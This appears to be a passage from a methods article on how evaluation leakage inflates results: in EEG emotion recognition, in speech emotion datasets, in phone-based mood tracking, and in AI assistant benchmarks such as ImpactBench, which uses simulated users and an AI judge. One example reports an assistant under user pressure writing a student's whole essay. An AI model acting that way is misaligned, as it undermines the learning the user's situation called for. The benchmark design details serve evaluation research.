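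How much of the gain from picking the best checkpoint is false is a harder question. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured it on SEED, another popular dataset, in which 15 people watched film clips meant to be positive, neutral or negative. They divided the clips so that two groups of trials, A and B, played no part in training. They then picked the checkpoint that did best on A, called h(A), and the one that did best on B, called h(B), and calculated two averages:

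selection score = ½ × [accuracy of h(A) on A + accuracy of h(B) on B]

exchanged score = ½ × [accuracy of h(A) on B + accuracy of h(B) on A]

The selection score is what a team would report if it chose a checkpoint by its test results. The exchanged score is the result of testing the same two checkpoints, each on trials that weren't used to choose it. It can never exceed the selection score, because h(A) by definition does at least as well on A as h(B) does, and h(B) does at least as well on B as h(A) does. The useful comparison is therefore how each score changes as the number of available checkpoints grows.

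In the first design, all the trials came from one recording session. When the number of checkpoints rose from five to 80, the main network's selection score rose by 6.24 points, while its exchanged score fell by 1.24 points. The 95% interval for the change in the exchanged score was −2.67 to 0.26, so the decline may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement. Choosing from more checkpoints had mostly turned up ones that happened to suit the trials used for selection.

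In the second design, the network trained on one session and A and B came from a different session with the same person. Suo and colleagues ran this on SEED and two related datasets, with a second, simpler network for comparison. These are the changes, in percentage points, when the number of checkpoints rose from five to 80:

| Dataset | Network | Selection score | Exchanged score |
|---|---|---|---|
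| SEED | Main | +8.06 | +4.47 |
| SEED | Simpler | +5.14 | +4.20 |
| SEED-IV | Main | +7.95 | +4.27 |
| SEED-IV | Simpler | +6.21 | +2.20 |
| SEED-V | Main | +9.08 | +2.75 |
| SEED-V | Simpler | +4.67 | +0.23 |

For the main network, between about a third and a little over half of the gain carried over to trials that had not influenced the choice of checkpoint. Luck can't explain this part of the gain, because lucky predictions on the trials used for the choice don't raise accuracy on other trials. Some checkpoints really were better for that person in that session, and the labels used for the choice helped to find them. Treating the whole gain as false would therefore underestimate how accurate those checkpoints can be on other trials from the session.

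The selection score still isn't valid despite the retained gain, since even here it rose by more than the exchanged score. The gain also depended on having labels from the session in question. When Suo and colleagues chose checkpoints using a separate validation session, having more checkpoints to choose from brought no clear improvement on any of the three datasets. A product could expect the gain only if its user first calibrated it by labelling some recordings in the same session.

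The experiments can't establish whether selection has a lasting benefit only when the training and test sessions differ, because the two designs also differed in the amount of training data, the number of trials in each group and the scaling of the main network's inputs. Each dataset had only 15 or 16 people, and some may have taken part in more than one.

The results show that published scores can't be corrected by subtracting a standard amount. If a team tuned its model on DEAP's test trials, its score is unreliable, but subtracting Khan and colleagues' 22 points would not reliably give the model's true accuracy. Measuring that would require running the model again on trials that had not influenced any of its settings, but only eight of the 101 papers provided working links to code or trained models, and most of that material was too incomplete to repeat the experiments.

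## Emotion labels fixed by the film or the script

Many emotion datasets label the film, so everyone who watches it gets the same label whatever they felt. DEAP instead takes its labels from the viewers' own ratings.

SEED, on which Suo and colleagues tested the choice of checkpoints, works this way. Its participants watched the same 15 clips in each of three sessions, five for each of three emotions, according to *Deep learning-based EEG emotion recognition*. The larger FACED dataset does the same with nine emotions, counting neutral. For *A Large Finer-grained Affective Computing EEG Dataset*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) recorded 123 people watching 28 clips, four neutral and three for each of the other eight emotions, such as joy, tenderness and disgust.

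FACED's participants also rated their feelings after every clip. On average, they gave the highest ratings to the emotion the clip was meant to produce, but the fixed labels are not right for every viewer. In this case of label contamination, a model that recognises a sad clip and predicts "sad" is counted as correct even if the viewer was unmoved.

A subject-wise split doesn't prevent this leakage. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, write the label as y = π(z), where z is the clip and π is the fixed list that gives each clip its emotion. The list works like the lookup table in the watermelon experiment, but it matches labels to clips instead of stretches of recording. Because the list is the same for every viewer, a model that learns it from some viewers can apply it to people who were not in the training data.

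Each clip has only one emotion, so a model could identify the emotion by recognising the clip. Researchers have mostly looked for faults other than this one. In their survey, Li, Yan and colleagues correctly argue that recognising a person doesn't help in emotion recognition, because each person goes through every emotion.

Xu and Plataniotis recommend also reporting results on datasets where the film doesn't fix the label, such as DEAP and AMIGOS. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people often react alike to the same film. *Feature Selection for Continuous within- and Cross-User EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* (Bendrich, Kumar and Scheme, 2022) gives an example from AMIGOS, where three annotators rated participants' facial expressions every 20 seconds. It reports that 97% of the samples from *The Dark Knight* had a low rating for pleasantness. A model that recognised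 the film and always answered "low" would be right for 97% of those samples.

### Recognising the clip from a new person's EEG

Xu and Plataniotis tested three published methods, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST. Each has an encoder, a network that turns a short piece of EEG into a list of numbers, and a classifier that predicts the emotion from those numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar output when different people watch the same clip. This is meant to remove differences between people, but it could also teach the encoder to recognise clips. Xu and Plataniotis did not test whether this was the cause.

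They first measured how well the encoder's output identified the clip by keeping the encoder fixed, training a simple model (a probe) to identify the clip from that output, and testing the probe on new people. A probe could beat chance just by detecting the emotion, since that narrows down the possible clips. SEED has five clips per emotion, so if the encoder detected emotion perfectly and nothing else, the probe would identify the clip 20% of the time. The table compares the probe's accuracy with chance and with the accuracy possible from emotion alone. In the two-class version of FACED, the classifier only has to tell positive clips from negative ones.

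| | FACED, two classes | FACED, nine emotions | SEED, three emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 4.2% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of the emotion only | 8.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| CLISA | 38.1% | 36.4% | 40.3% |
| MSHCL | 27.0% | 25.5% | – |
| DAEST | 58.5% | 55.3% | 43.9% |

The probes identified the right clip six to fifteen times as often as expected by chance. On two-class FACED and on SEED, they also did far better than would be possible from knowing only the emotion. The nine-emotion results are less clear because only DAEST was well above that limit. The table has no result for MSHCL on SEED because Xu and Plataniotis could not reproduce the published 89.3%; their rerun reached 48.2%.

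Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, found the same kind of information in SEED with a different network. The network identified the clip for 66.8% of segments when it had trained on other segments from the same recordings, and for 19.1% when tested on two new people. Timing probably explains much of the first figure, because the segments were split at random between training and testing. The second figure is lower than the probes' results but still almost three times chance.

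Timing can't explain the FACED results as easily, because Chen and colleagues varied the clip order between participants. The encoders were probably detecting brain responses to features such as brightness, cuts and speech, which differ between clips and affect most viewers in similar ways. These scores may depend on brain activity, unlike the watermelon results, but that activity need not be related to emotion.

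### Meaningless categories and extrasensory perception

The next test used categories unrelated to emotion, an idea from research on pictures. Kilgallen and colleagues studied a popular dataset in which ten people each saw 72 images 72 times. The images came from six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. They appeared in random order, which avoids the fault of Spampinato's blocks, but the dataset is still open to the repeated-stimulus confound, in which a model learns the response to a particular image and links it to that image's category. Kilgallen and colleagues found this confound in 18 of the 19 papers that had used the dataset to predict categories. The remaining paper gave too little detail to judge.

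They trained each model once and tested it on both familiar and new images. The most accurate network scored 51.3% on familiar images and 43.3% on new ones. Guessing gives 16.7%, so EEG contains information about the category of a picture. However, the confound exaggerated progress in the field, because the scores of better models were more inflated. Each one-point gain on familiar images corresponded to a gain of only about 0.74 points on new ones.

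Kilgallen and colleagues then showed that the same procedure could appear to prove extrasensory perception. Suppose researchers repeatedly show people photographs of strangers' faces and train a model to predict each stranger's star sign from the viewer's EEG. If the same faces appear in training and testing, the model can match each EEG response to a face from training and output that face's star sign. It would beat chance, and the researchers could present this as evidence that people unconsciously sense each other's star signs.

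They demonstrated this with the existing images instead of running a study with faces. They sorted the 72 images into 12 meaningless groups, each with one image from every real category, so the images in a group had nothing in common that a model could learn. On familiar images, the 14 models' accuracy ranged from 9.9% to 19.5%, and 13 models were significantly above the chance level of about 8.3%. No model was significantly above chance on new images.

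Using more images per category does not solve the problem. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind also tested meaningless groups of 23 images each in their earlier paper, *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding* (2024). With five groups, guessing gives 20% accuracy, but the models scored 22% to 31%.

Xu and Plataniotis applied this test to film clips and new viewers. For SEED, they made five groups, each with one positive, one neutral and one negative clip. CLISA's accuracy in identifying the group was 39 points higher for familiar clips than for new ones, and DAEST's was 47 points higher. On FACED, the differences ranged from 6 to 25 points across the three methods.

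Clip-specific information therefore carries over from one person to another, and a classifier can use it. The test doesn't show that the emotion classifiers relied on it, because a classifier trained on meaningless groups has nothing else to learn. Xu and Plataniotis had to test the emotion classifiers on new clips to find out whether they did.

### Holding out people and clips together

Bendrich and colleagues had used such a test, which they call leave-one-person-and-movie-out, on AMIGOS. When the test data come from one person watching one film, the training data exclude everything else from that person and everyone else's recordings from that film. The test simulates use with new people in new situations, where most claims about emotion recognition imply that it works.

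Holding out clips also leaves fewer for training, which could lower accuracy by itself. Xu and Plataniotis controlled for this by training each classifier on a reduced set of people and clips, then testing it on the people it hadn't seen, once with clips from the training set and once with new clips. The amount of training data was therefore the same in both tests.

They then repeated everything with shuffled training labels to see what difference the procedure would produce when there was nothing to learn. These are the results for two-class FACED, in balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%:

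| Method | Labels | Familiar clips | New clips | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | Real | 71.72% | 60.21% | 11.51 |
| CLISA | Shuffled | 55.33% | 61.71% | −6.39 |
| MSHCL | Real | 76.42% | 74.02% | 2.40 |
| MSHCL | Shuffled | 55.43% | 58.37% | −2.94 |
| DAEST | Real | 81.76% | 61.01% | 20.75 |
| DAEST | Shuffled | 54.73% | 60.10% | −5.37 |

With real labels, CLISA's accuracy fell by 71.72 − 60.21 = 11.51 points on new clips. With shuffled labels it rose by 6.39 points, even though the classifier had learned nothing about emotion. The procedure itself was therefore hiding some of the loss, and subtracting its effect gives the corrected figure:

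corrected drop = 11.51 − (−6.39) = 17.90

The shuffled scores exceed 50% because all three methods, as published, keep the version of the classifier that scores best on the test data. This is the checkpoint error described in the previous section. It inflates the results for new clips more because those test sets are smaller, so their scores vary more by chance.

The correction assumes that luck adds the same amount whether or not the labels contain real information. This may not be exactly true, because Suo and colleagues found that some of the gain from choosing checkpoints can be real. But every method in the table shows a loss even without the correction.

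More worryingly, the table shows that on new clips, CLISA did slightly worse with real labels than with shuffled ones, and DAEST did only about one point better. These results provide almost no evidence that either method can detect emotion in a new person watching a new clip. MSHCL did about 16 points better with real labels, so it seems to have learned something that carries over to new clips.

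Across all the datasets, these were the corrected losses:

| Method | FACED, two classes | FACED, nine emotions | SEED, three emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 17.90 | 25.99 | 12.12 |
| MSHCL | 5.35 | 2.17 | – |
| DAEST | 26.12 | 44.43 | 12.19 |

The 44-point loss is the hardest to interpret. In each round of the nine-emotion test, the new clips came from only three emotions, and removing those clips left the classifier with less training material for those emotions. This shortage may explain some of the loss, although the correction should remove part of its effect.

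Xu and Plataniotis call the losses a lower bound on how much of the accuracy comes from memorising clips, because they held out clips only when training the classifier. The encoder had already trained on every clip, including the held-out ones. The losses might be larger if those clips were also held out of the encoder's training.

That argument is sound, but a classifier can also lose accuracy on new clips for other reasons. Three clips are a small sample of the films that might make someone feel tender, and a fourth may produce a somewhat different feeling. A classifier that had learned real signs of emotion from the first three could still do worse on it. The losses therefore don't measure memorisation alone, but they do show how much accuracy falls when the film changes, which matters more to anyone who wants to use the model.

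### Accuracy on new people and new clips in 2026

Xu and Plataniotis cite two methods with published accuracies of 97.7% and 92.4% on SEED. Stricter tests give much lower accuracies, but they use related datasets with more emotions to tell apart.

Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Generative-Contrastive Representation Learning for Cross-Dataset EEG-Based Emotion Recognition*, first trained their network on FACED and then adapted it to SEED-IV and SEED-V, whose participants saw different clips in each session. These are its accuracies on people it had not seen:

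| Dataset | Chance level | Familiar clips | New clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-IV, four emotions | 25% | 41.5% | 40.1% |
| SEED-V, five emotions | 20% | 35.0% | 33.6% |

The network lost only 1.4 points on new clips, and six rival models lost between 0.1 and 2.3. Weng and colleagues take the small loss as a sign that their network relies little on particular videos. This is plausible, partly because its first round of training used clips from another dataset. But the two tests may have used different amounts of training data, so the comparison is less controlled than Xu and Plataniotis's.

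The results suggest that EEG contains some information about emotion that carries over to new people and new films. But the network was wrong about 60% of the time with four emotions and 66% of the time with five. These error rates are too high for an application that depends on knowing what one person feels at a given moment.

Some evaluations that look strict still test the model on clips used in training. *Local-Global Feature Fusion for Subject-Independent EEG Emotion Recognition* (Zhou, McEvoy and Valderrama, 2026) reports 40.1% accuracy on the seven emotions of SEED-VII, where guessing gives 14.3%. The researchers held out one person at a time, but the other participants had watched the same 80 clips, so the score doesn't show how well the model would do on new clips.

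### Actors who share a script

The same fault can occur without EEG or films. IEMOCAP is a widely used collection of about 12 hours of acted speech. Ten actors worked in pairs, improvising some dialogues and performing others from scripts, and annotators labelled the emotion in each line. Most researchers hold out one pair of actors at a time for testing. But different pairs performed the same scripts, so a model trained on transcripts may be tested on almost the same lines it was trained on.

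Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, compared three ways of splitting the data: dividing the lines at random, holding out pairs of actors, and holding out both the actors and a script. The first two inflated the results of the model that used transcripts. Holding out the actors was enough for the model that used sound, because its inputs were features such as pitch and loudness, not the words. They plot these differences without giving figures, but call the usual split "highly optimistic" for text.

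With both actors and scripts held out, the better text model had an average recall of 55.2% and the audio model 56.0%. Average recall is the share of each emotion's lines that a model labels correctly, averaged over the four emotions, so guessing gives 25%. Earlier studies had found text far better than audio on IEMOCAP, but that advantage disappeared in this test. These figures may still be slightly high, because Pepino and colleagues chose some of their settings using results on the same dataset.

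Words can still help a model recognize emotion. On a collection of podcast recordings, where the test speakers were new, the text model scored 51.0% and the audio model 45.7%. Combining text and audio worked better than using either alone on both datasets. The IEMOCAP results exaggerated a real benefit, and only a test with new scripts could show by how much.

### Scenarios written to elicit a harm

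Test conversations for AI assistants often start from a written scenario, which can determine the label just as a film clip or a script can. To test whether an assistant encourages dependence, for example, a benchmark might include a scenario in which a lonely user tells the assistant that nobody else understands them. If developers label every conversation from this scenario "encourages dependence" and train a judge model on those labels, the judge can learn to associate lonely users with the label. It would then score well on further conversations from the same scenario without evaluating the assistant's replies.

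Having experts label each conversation separately helps, but a judge could still predict most of the labels from the user's opening message. Some scenarios will produce the harm in nearly every conversation and others in almost none, much as *The Dark Knight* produced low ratings in nearly every sample.

Developers can check for this by having a simple model predict the expert labels from the opening message alone. If the simple model does about as well as the judge does with the whole conversation, the judge's accuracy is no evidence that it can assess the assistant. A better test set would pair each scenario with both harmful and harmless replies, so that the wording of the scenario no longer predicts the label. Developers should also test the judge on scenarios not used to train or tune it.

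If a scenario makes clear which harm it tests for, the assistant may also respond more carefully than it would to a real user who mentions loneliness in passing while asking about something else. Holding out scenarios wouldn't fix this, because the problem is their wording. The scenarios would have to resemble what real users write.

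## Mood tracking by phone: beating a person's own average

A film clip or a script can reveal an emotion label, and so can a person's usual mood. When people rate their mood every day for weeks, most of them report much the same mood most of the time. If one user is usually cheerful and another is usually low, an app can predict both their ratings fairly well from their averages, without detecting anything about how either feels that day.

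*Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) defines the personal baseline as the guess that each person is in their own usual state. The guess is the person's average for a mood score, and their most frequent answer for a yes-or-no question such as whether they are stressed. This guess alone explains over 80% of the variance in some mood measures. The population baseline is weaker because it makes the same guess for everybody. *An example of how false conclusions could be made* (DeMasi and Recht, 2017) shows the ratings of two people whose usual moods were so different that the most common rating across the pair was typical of neither.

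### How an average can explain 80% of the variance

Suppose people rate their mood from 0 to 100. Their personal averages have a standard deviation of 10, and each person's ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5. The total variance is 10² + 5² = 125. Differences between people account for 100 of this, so knowing each person's average explains 100/125, or 80%, of the variance in ratings.

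The population baseline has a typical error of √125, or about 11.2 points, and the personal baseline has one of 5 points. A model with a typical error of 5 points therefore seems to cut the error by more than half compared with the population baseline, and its predictions could correlate with the real ratings at 0.89. But it would be no more accurate than predicting each person's own average every time.

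The same arithmetic can make real progress look small. A model that also explained a fifth of the variation within each person would account for 105/125 of the variance, or 84%. That is only four percentage points more than the personal average explains, even though the added points are the only part that tracks changes in mood.

DeMasi and colleagues propose a measure that isolates this part:

user lift = personal baseline error − model error

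The error can be the percentage of wrong predictions or the root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical error size that gives extra weight to large misses. In the example, the model that explains 84% has an RMSE of √20, or about 4.5, so its user lift is about 0.5 points. Researchers calculate the lift for each person and use a permutation test to check whether the average is above zero. They also report how much the lift varies between people, because the average can be above zero even if the model does worse than the guess for some of them.

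### Stress and happiness from GPS data

DeMasi and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. StudentLife followed American university students for a term, and 15 of them had enough data. Friends and Family followed people at another American university and their families, and 31 of them had enough data. The researchers used each day's GPS data to calculate features such as time spent at home, the number of places visited and how routine the day was. They trained a separate model for each person and tested it on one held-out day at a time.

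| Prediction | Personal baseline error | Model error | User lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stressed or not | 29.19% | 29.09% | 0.10 | 0.481 |
| Friends and Family, happy or not | 16.51% | 18.67% | −2.17 | 0.967 |
| Friends and Family, stressed or not | 25.17% | 23.35% | 1.82 | 0.240 |
| StudentLife, stress level | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.988 |
| Friends and Family, happiness level | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.999 |
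| Friends and Family, stress level | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.000 |

The models clearly beat the population baseline, and their errors were similar to those in published studies. But none had a user lift significantly above zero.

In the last three rows, the models appear to do worse than guessing each person's average, probably because of how that average was calculated. DeMasi and colleagues used all of a person's days, including the day being predicted, which the model could not see. With 30 days of data, a model that used no phone data and predicted the average of the other 29 days would have an error about 3% larger than the baseline. The gaps in those rows are about that size, so the models had probably learned nothing from the phone data.

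The samples are small and drawn from universities, and a modest benefit, such as the 1.82 points for stress, could be real. DeMasi and colleagues acknowledge that people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make their personal averages easier to beat.

DeMasi and colleagues reviewed papers published since 2010 that used sensor data to predict people's repeated ratings of their own mood or stress, and found that about 77% did not report a personal baseline. They say these papers used a population baseline instead, but only about half of all the papers reported one, so at least a quarter must have reported neither.

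A model can beat the personal baseline. *Well-Being Tracking via Smartphone-Measured Activity and Sleep* (DeMasi, 2017) used phone motion data from 53 students to predict whether each day's mood was below that student's own median, so knowing who was usually cheerful did not help. The average user lift was 5.4 percentage points for mood and 4.9 for energy, both statistically significant, but the mood lift for individual students ranged from −22 to 35 points. The reported results are for the type of model that scored best, so they may be slightly too high.

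A mood-tracking app may work least well for severely depressed people, who need it most but are often less active. In a preliminary analysis of 39 people, DeMasi and Recht found that location data improved predictions more for participants who moved around more.

### When a person's past is fair to use

Using a weak baseline inflates results in the same way as identity confounding, because researchers credit the sensors with accuracy that comes from knowing the user. It is not strictly data leakage, though. If someone has rated their mood in an app for a month, the app already has their average, and a model may legitimately use it.

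The right comparison depends on whether the app will have earlier ratings from the user. A new user has no personal average, so researchers should use a subject-wise split and compare the model with the population baseline. For an existing user, the model has to beat the average of that person's earlier ratings. It should also beat their most recent rating, because a low mood can last for days and the last rating may predict the next one better than the long-run average does.

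A permutation test can show how much of a score comes from knowing the person. Researchers would shuffle each person's mood ratings among that person's own days, whereas Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled diagnoses between people. Shuffling within each person preserves everyone's average but breaks the link between a day's phone data and that day's mood. Any accuracy that remains above the population baseline comes from knowing who the person is.

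### Information from later weeks

Saeb and colleagues warned that a random split can also let a model train on a person's later data and be tested on their earlier data. Holding out one day at a time, as both of DeMasi's studies did, has the same effect, so the five-point improvement among the students might shrink if the models trained only on earlier days. The GPS models showed no clear benefit even when they could train on later days.

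Future data can also leak in through the features. Researchers often subtract a person's average from each measurement, because a resting heart rate of 70 may be high for one person and normal for another. Suppose someone's resting heart rate is 60 for three healthy months and 70 for the next three, when they are depressed. Their average over the whole study is 65, so every healthy day is 5 below average and every depressed day is 5 above. A live app can only average the days so far, so it would have calculated a deviation of zero throughout the healthy months.

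In *Using Wearable Device and Machine Learning to Predict Mood Symptoms*, Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) followed 24 people with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of depression and mania, for an average of about six months. Smartwatches recorded the participants' heart rate, sleep and movement. Adding each person's deviations from their own whole-study averages raised the main model's accuracy from 79% to 83% for depressive symptoms and from 83% to 91% for manic symptoms.

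Deviations from a person's norm may be informative, but they could also have helped the model recognise patients. For seven measurements, the model received both the raw value and the deviation. Subtracting one from the other gives the patient's average, which is the same on all of that patient's days. Logistic regression, which can do this subtraction directly, improved most at detecting depression, from 63% to 86%. Recognising patients would inflate the scores only if the same patients were in both the training and test data. Wu and colleagues describe five-fold cross-validation but don't mention keeping each patient's days in the same fold.

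The accuracies are also less impressive than they sound. The data had 1,330 days without depressive symptoms and 338 with them, so always guessing "no symptoms" would be right about 80% of the time. For mania, there were 1,956 days without symptoms and 59 with them, so the same guess would be right 97% of the time, more often than the model's 91%. Only 17% of the days the model flagged as manic were labeled manic.

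A constant guess would never detect an episode, so accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. The model's AUCs of 0.89 for depression and 0.88 for mania are well above chance, but a model could get a high AUC by recognising which patients were ill most often. Wu and colleagues did not report a personal baseline that would rule this out.

### Weekly questionnaires assigned to seven days

The mood labels in that study came from questionnaires about the past week. Participants received a reminder every Sunday at 9 p.m., and the researchers assigned the result to each of the preceding seven days, a practice known as backfilling.

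Nair and D'Souza argue in *Enhancing Predictive Accuracy of Mood Symptoms Using Wearable Devices and Machine Learning*, a March 2026 letter to *JMIR Medical Informatics*, that asking patients to rate a whole week's mood at once may be unreliable in bipolar disorder. A patient who feels low on Sunday may project that feeling onto the whole week, so that Tuesday's heart rate is labelled with the wrong mood. They suggest asking for a quick rating once or twice a day. They also point out that arguments and pressure at work affect heart rate and sleep, and recommend a daily question about stress.

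Wu and colleagues had already acknowledged that late questionnaires could make the labels less reliable. According to the journal's editorial notice, their corresponding author had the chance to respond to the letter but did not. In early December 2026, the journal's list of works citing *Using Wearable Device and Machine Learning to Predict Mood Symptoms* included the letter but no reply.

Wrong labels usually make a model look worse, but backfilling can also inflate its score, which isn't discussed in the letter. Seven days share one label, much as the segments of a DEAP video share one rating, so splitting the days at random between training and test sets causes the same kind of leakage. The 59 manic days could have come from as few as nine questionnaires. Researchers need to keep all the days from one questionnaire in the same set.

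Backfilling also limits what the results can show about forecasting. Wu and colleagues' model matched sensor data to symptoms from the same week, although they present it as a way to detect upcoming episodes. A forecast has to use data from before the period it predicts. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher et al., 2026) describes a study that used 18 days of data to predict mood episodes in the next three days and reported AUCs of 0.84 to 0.93.

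Forecasting is usually harder than detection. In *Differentiating Pediatric Bipolar Disorder, Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder, and Other Psychopathologies*, a model detected severe mood in children on the same day with an AUC of 0.84 and predicted it for the next day with an AUC of 0.78. These results come from a revised analysis that, unlike an earlier version, kept each patient's data together. The model also used the children's own daily energy ratings, so the results don't measure how well the motion sensors work alone.

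These weaknesses are common in research on bipolar disorder. A review by Kutcher and colleagues found that samples were small and that clinical labels were infrequent or misaligned with the sensor data. Most studies had not tested their models on an independent dataset.

### Detecting depression in other years and at other universities

The largest such tests of depression detection come from *GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which combined phone and wearable data collected from 534 students at two American universities in 2018 and 2019. The team rebuilt nine published methods for detecting at least mild depressive symptoms. On the new data, the methods scored on average 18.9% below their published results. Part of this gap may be because the team had to leave out certain sensors and rebuild methods without the original code.

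They also tried eight general techniques for making models work better on unfamiliar data. When they held out one university and year at a time, the best of these models had an AUC of 54.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Their own method, Reorder, did at least 3.4 points better than the others. It trains a network both to detect depression and to put shuffled days back in order, so that the network learns how behaviour normally continues from one day to the next.

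A companion paper, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, covers four years at one university, from 2018 to 2021, with 497 students. Each spring, they wore fitness trackers and answered short weekly surveys for ten weeks. The researchers tested 18 algorithms on whether a student had reported at least mild symptoms, using the previous four weeks of sensor data. These are the balanced accuracies for four of them:

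| Method | Same students, last fifth of their data | Held-out year | Returning students, different year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules found in daily behaviour | 69.1% | 50.2% | 49.4% |
| A model for each sensor, then combined | 64.9% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| Reorder | 62.6% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| Logistic regression on location and screen use | 55.7% | 53.6% | 56.5% |

The method that did best on later weeks from the same students was no better than guessing when tested on a year it had not been trained on. The pandemic explains part of the difficulty, since daily steps fell by nearly half in 2020. But when the researchers trained models on the two years before the pandemic and tested them on the two after it began, or the reverse, the best score was 52.8%, not far below the best for a single held-out year.

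The 69.1% may not reflect any ability to follow changes in mood. The paper's only baseline always predicts the population's most common label, which scores 50%. A model trained on the first 80% of a student's data could beat that just by learning whether the student was usually depressed. The sensor data do identify people. Given 50 days from each participant in each year, a simple model matched further days to the right one of 705 sets of records 46% of the time, compared with about 0.14% by chance. A baseline that predicted each student's own most common label would have shown how much of the 69.1% remained to be explained.

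Later work has made modest progress. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, trained a language model to describe a person's sensor data in words and then predict their symptoms from the description alone. On datasets held out of training, its average error for depression was 3.2% to 9.6% lower than that of strong methods without language models. This is an improvement on new people, but comparing the method with other models doesn't show whether it can track changes in one person's symptoms. *OAK-Mind* (November 2026) still describes generalisation as a challenge, and cites a study in which predicting depression from GPS data worked much less well in a large, varied sample than in a smaller group of students.

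### Predicting loneliness or wellbeing from chat logs

DeMasi and colleagues note that user lift applies to any prediction of repeated measurements, such as body weight or sleep. It should therefore apply to claims that a model can infer a user's loneliness or wellbeing from conversations with an AI assistant.

Suppose users fill in a loneliness questionnaire every week, and their scores vary as in the worked example. A model could identify each person from their vocabulary and favourite subjects, predict their usual score every week, and explain 80% of the variance while missing every week in which someone became lonelier. To support a claim about tracking, the developers would have to train on earlier weeks, test on later ones and report the user lift over each person's earlier average. If the questionnaire asks about the past week, a test that uses that week's chats can show only that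 the model detects loneliness. To show that the model forecasts loneliness, the test would have to use only chats from before that week.

Testing a claim about new users requires a subject-wise split instead. A good result would show that chats reveal who tends to be lonely. That could be useful for offering support, but it would not show that the model can detect changes in a person's loneliness.

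This matters most when developers use the predictions to compare assistants. If a new version of an assistant makes people lonelier, the effect will appear as a change from their usual level. A model with no user lift could give the same users the same scores before and after the update, and the developers would conclude that the update had done no harm. Even if a model does detect the change, showing that the assistant caused it requires a trial with a comparison group.

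## ImpactBench: scoring AI assistants with simulated users and an AI judge

In October 2026, the MIT Media Lab and several universities released ImpactBench, which scores AI assistants using simulated users and a judge model. Unlike inferring loneliness from chat logs, it doesn't require real users, weeks of their conversations or repeated questionnaires. It doesn't predict any real person's state, so identity confounding can't occur. But language models carry out most of the steps, from drafting the criteria to giving the verdicts, and some of those models are also among the ten that the benchmark scores.

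### From a metric to a pass rate

The basic unit is a metric: one behaviour that an assistant should or should not show. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues produced the scores in five steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 drafted metrics from 26 benchmarks, some already published and some submitted by experts. Researchers then revised, merged or removed the drafts. Of the final 809 metrics, 460 describe desirable behaviours, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning. The other 349 describe harmful ones, such as making value judgments on a user's behalf.
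2. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios for each metric, which the team adapted for a teenager and for an adult. A scenario sets out who the user is, what help they want and how they will test the assistant at certain turns.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in all 4,854 scenarios, once with each of ten assistants, for a total of 48,540 conversations. Each had at most six turns, a turn being one message from the user and one reply.
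4. GPT-5.6 Luna read each transcript and decided whether the behaviour occurred.
5. A program turned the verdicts into passes and fails. An assistant passes if it shows a desirable behaviour or avoids a harmful one.

In the paper's example, a learner can't choose between a design course and a programming course and asks the assistant to decide. The desirable behaviour is to invite the learner to weigh the options against their own interests. The simulated user presses for a direct answer and may bring up an enrolment deadline in the third turn. An assistant that compares the courses but never invites the learner to think about them would fail.

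Overall, the assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The last column of this table gives each model's other connections to the benchmark:

| Assistant | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Connection to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | Same family as the judge |
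| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | Judge |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | Simulated user |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | Drafted the metrics |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | – |

The assistants did best on privacy and security, scoring 80.6% on desirable behaviours and 72.8% on harmful ones. They did worse on learning and skill development, scoring 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The assistant first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it supplied both and then wrote the whole essay.

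### How precise the scores are

Desirable behaviours account for 460 × 6 × 10 = 27,600 of the conversations. If these were all independent, the uncertainty around the 68.7% would be tiny:

standard error = √(0.687 × 0.313 / 27,600) ≈ 0.0028

The 95% interval would then run from 68.2% to 69.2%. The published interval is 66.2% to 71.0%, more than four times as wide.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues got the wider interval by resampling whole metrics 10,000 times, keeping all 60 conversations about each metric together. This is the right approach because conversations about the same metric tend to have the same outcome. The published interval implies that the 27,600 conversations carry about as much information as 1,430 independent ones (their effective sample size), and that the correlation between conversations about the same metric is roughly 0.3.

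Even the wider interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of metrics. Each assistant went through each scenario once, so the interval does not include how much the scores would change if the team reran the conversations or the judging.

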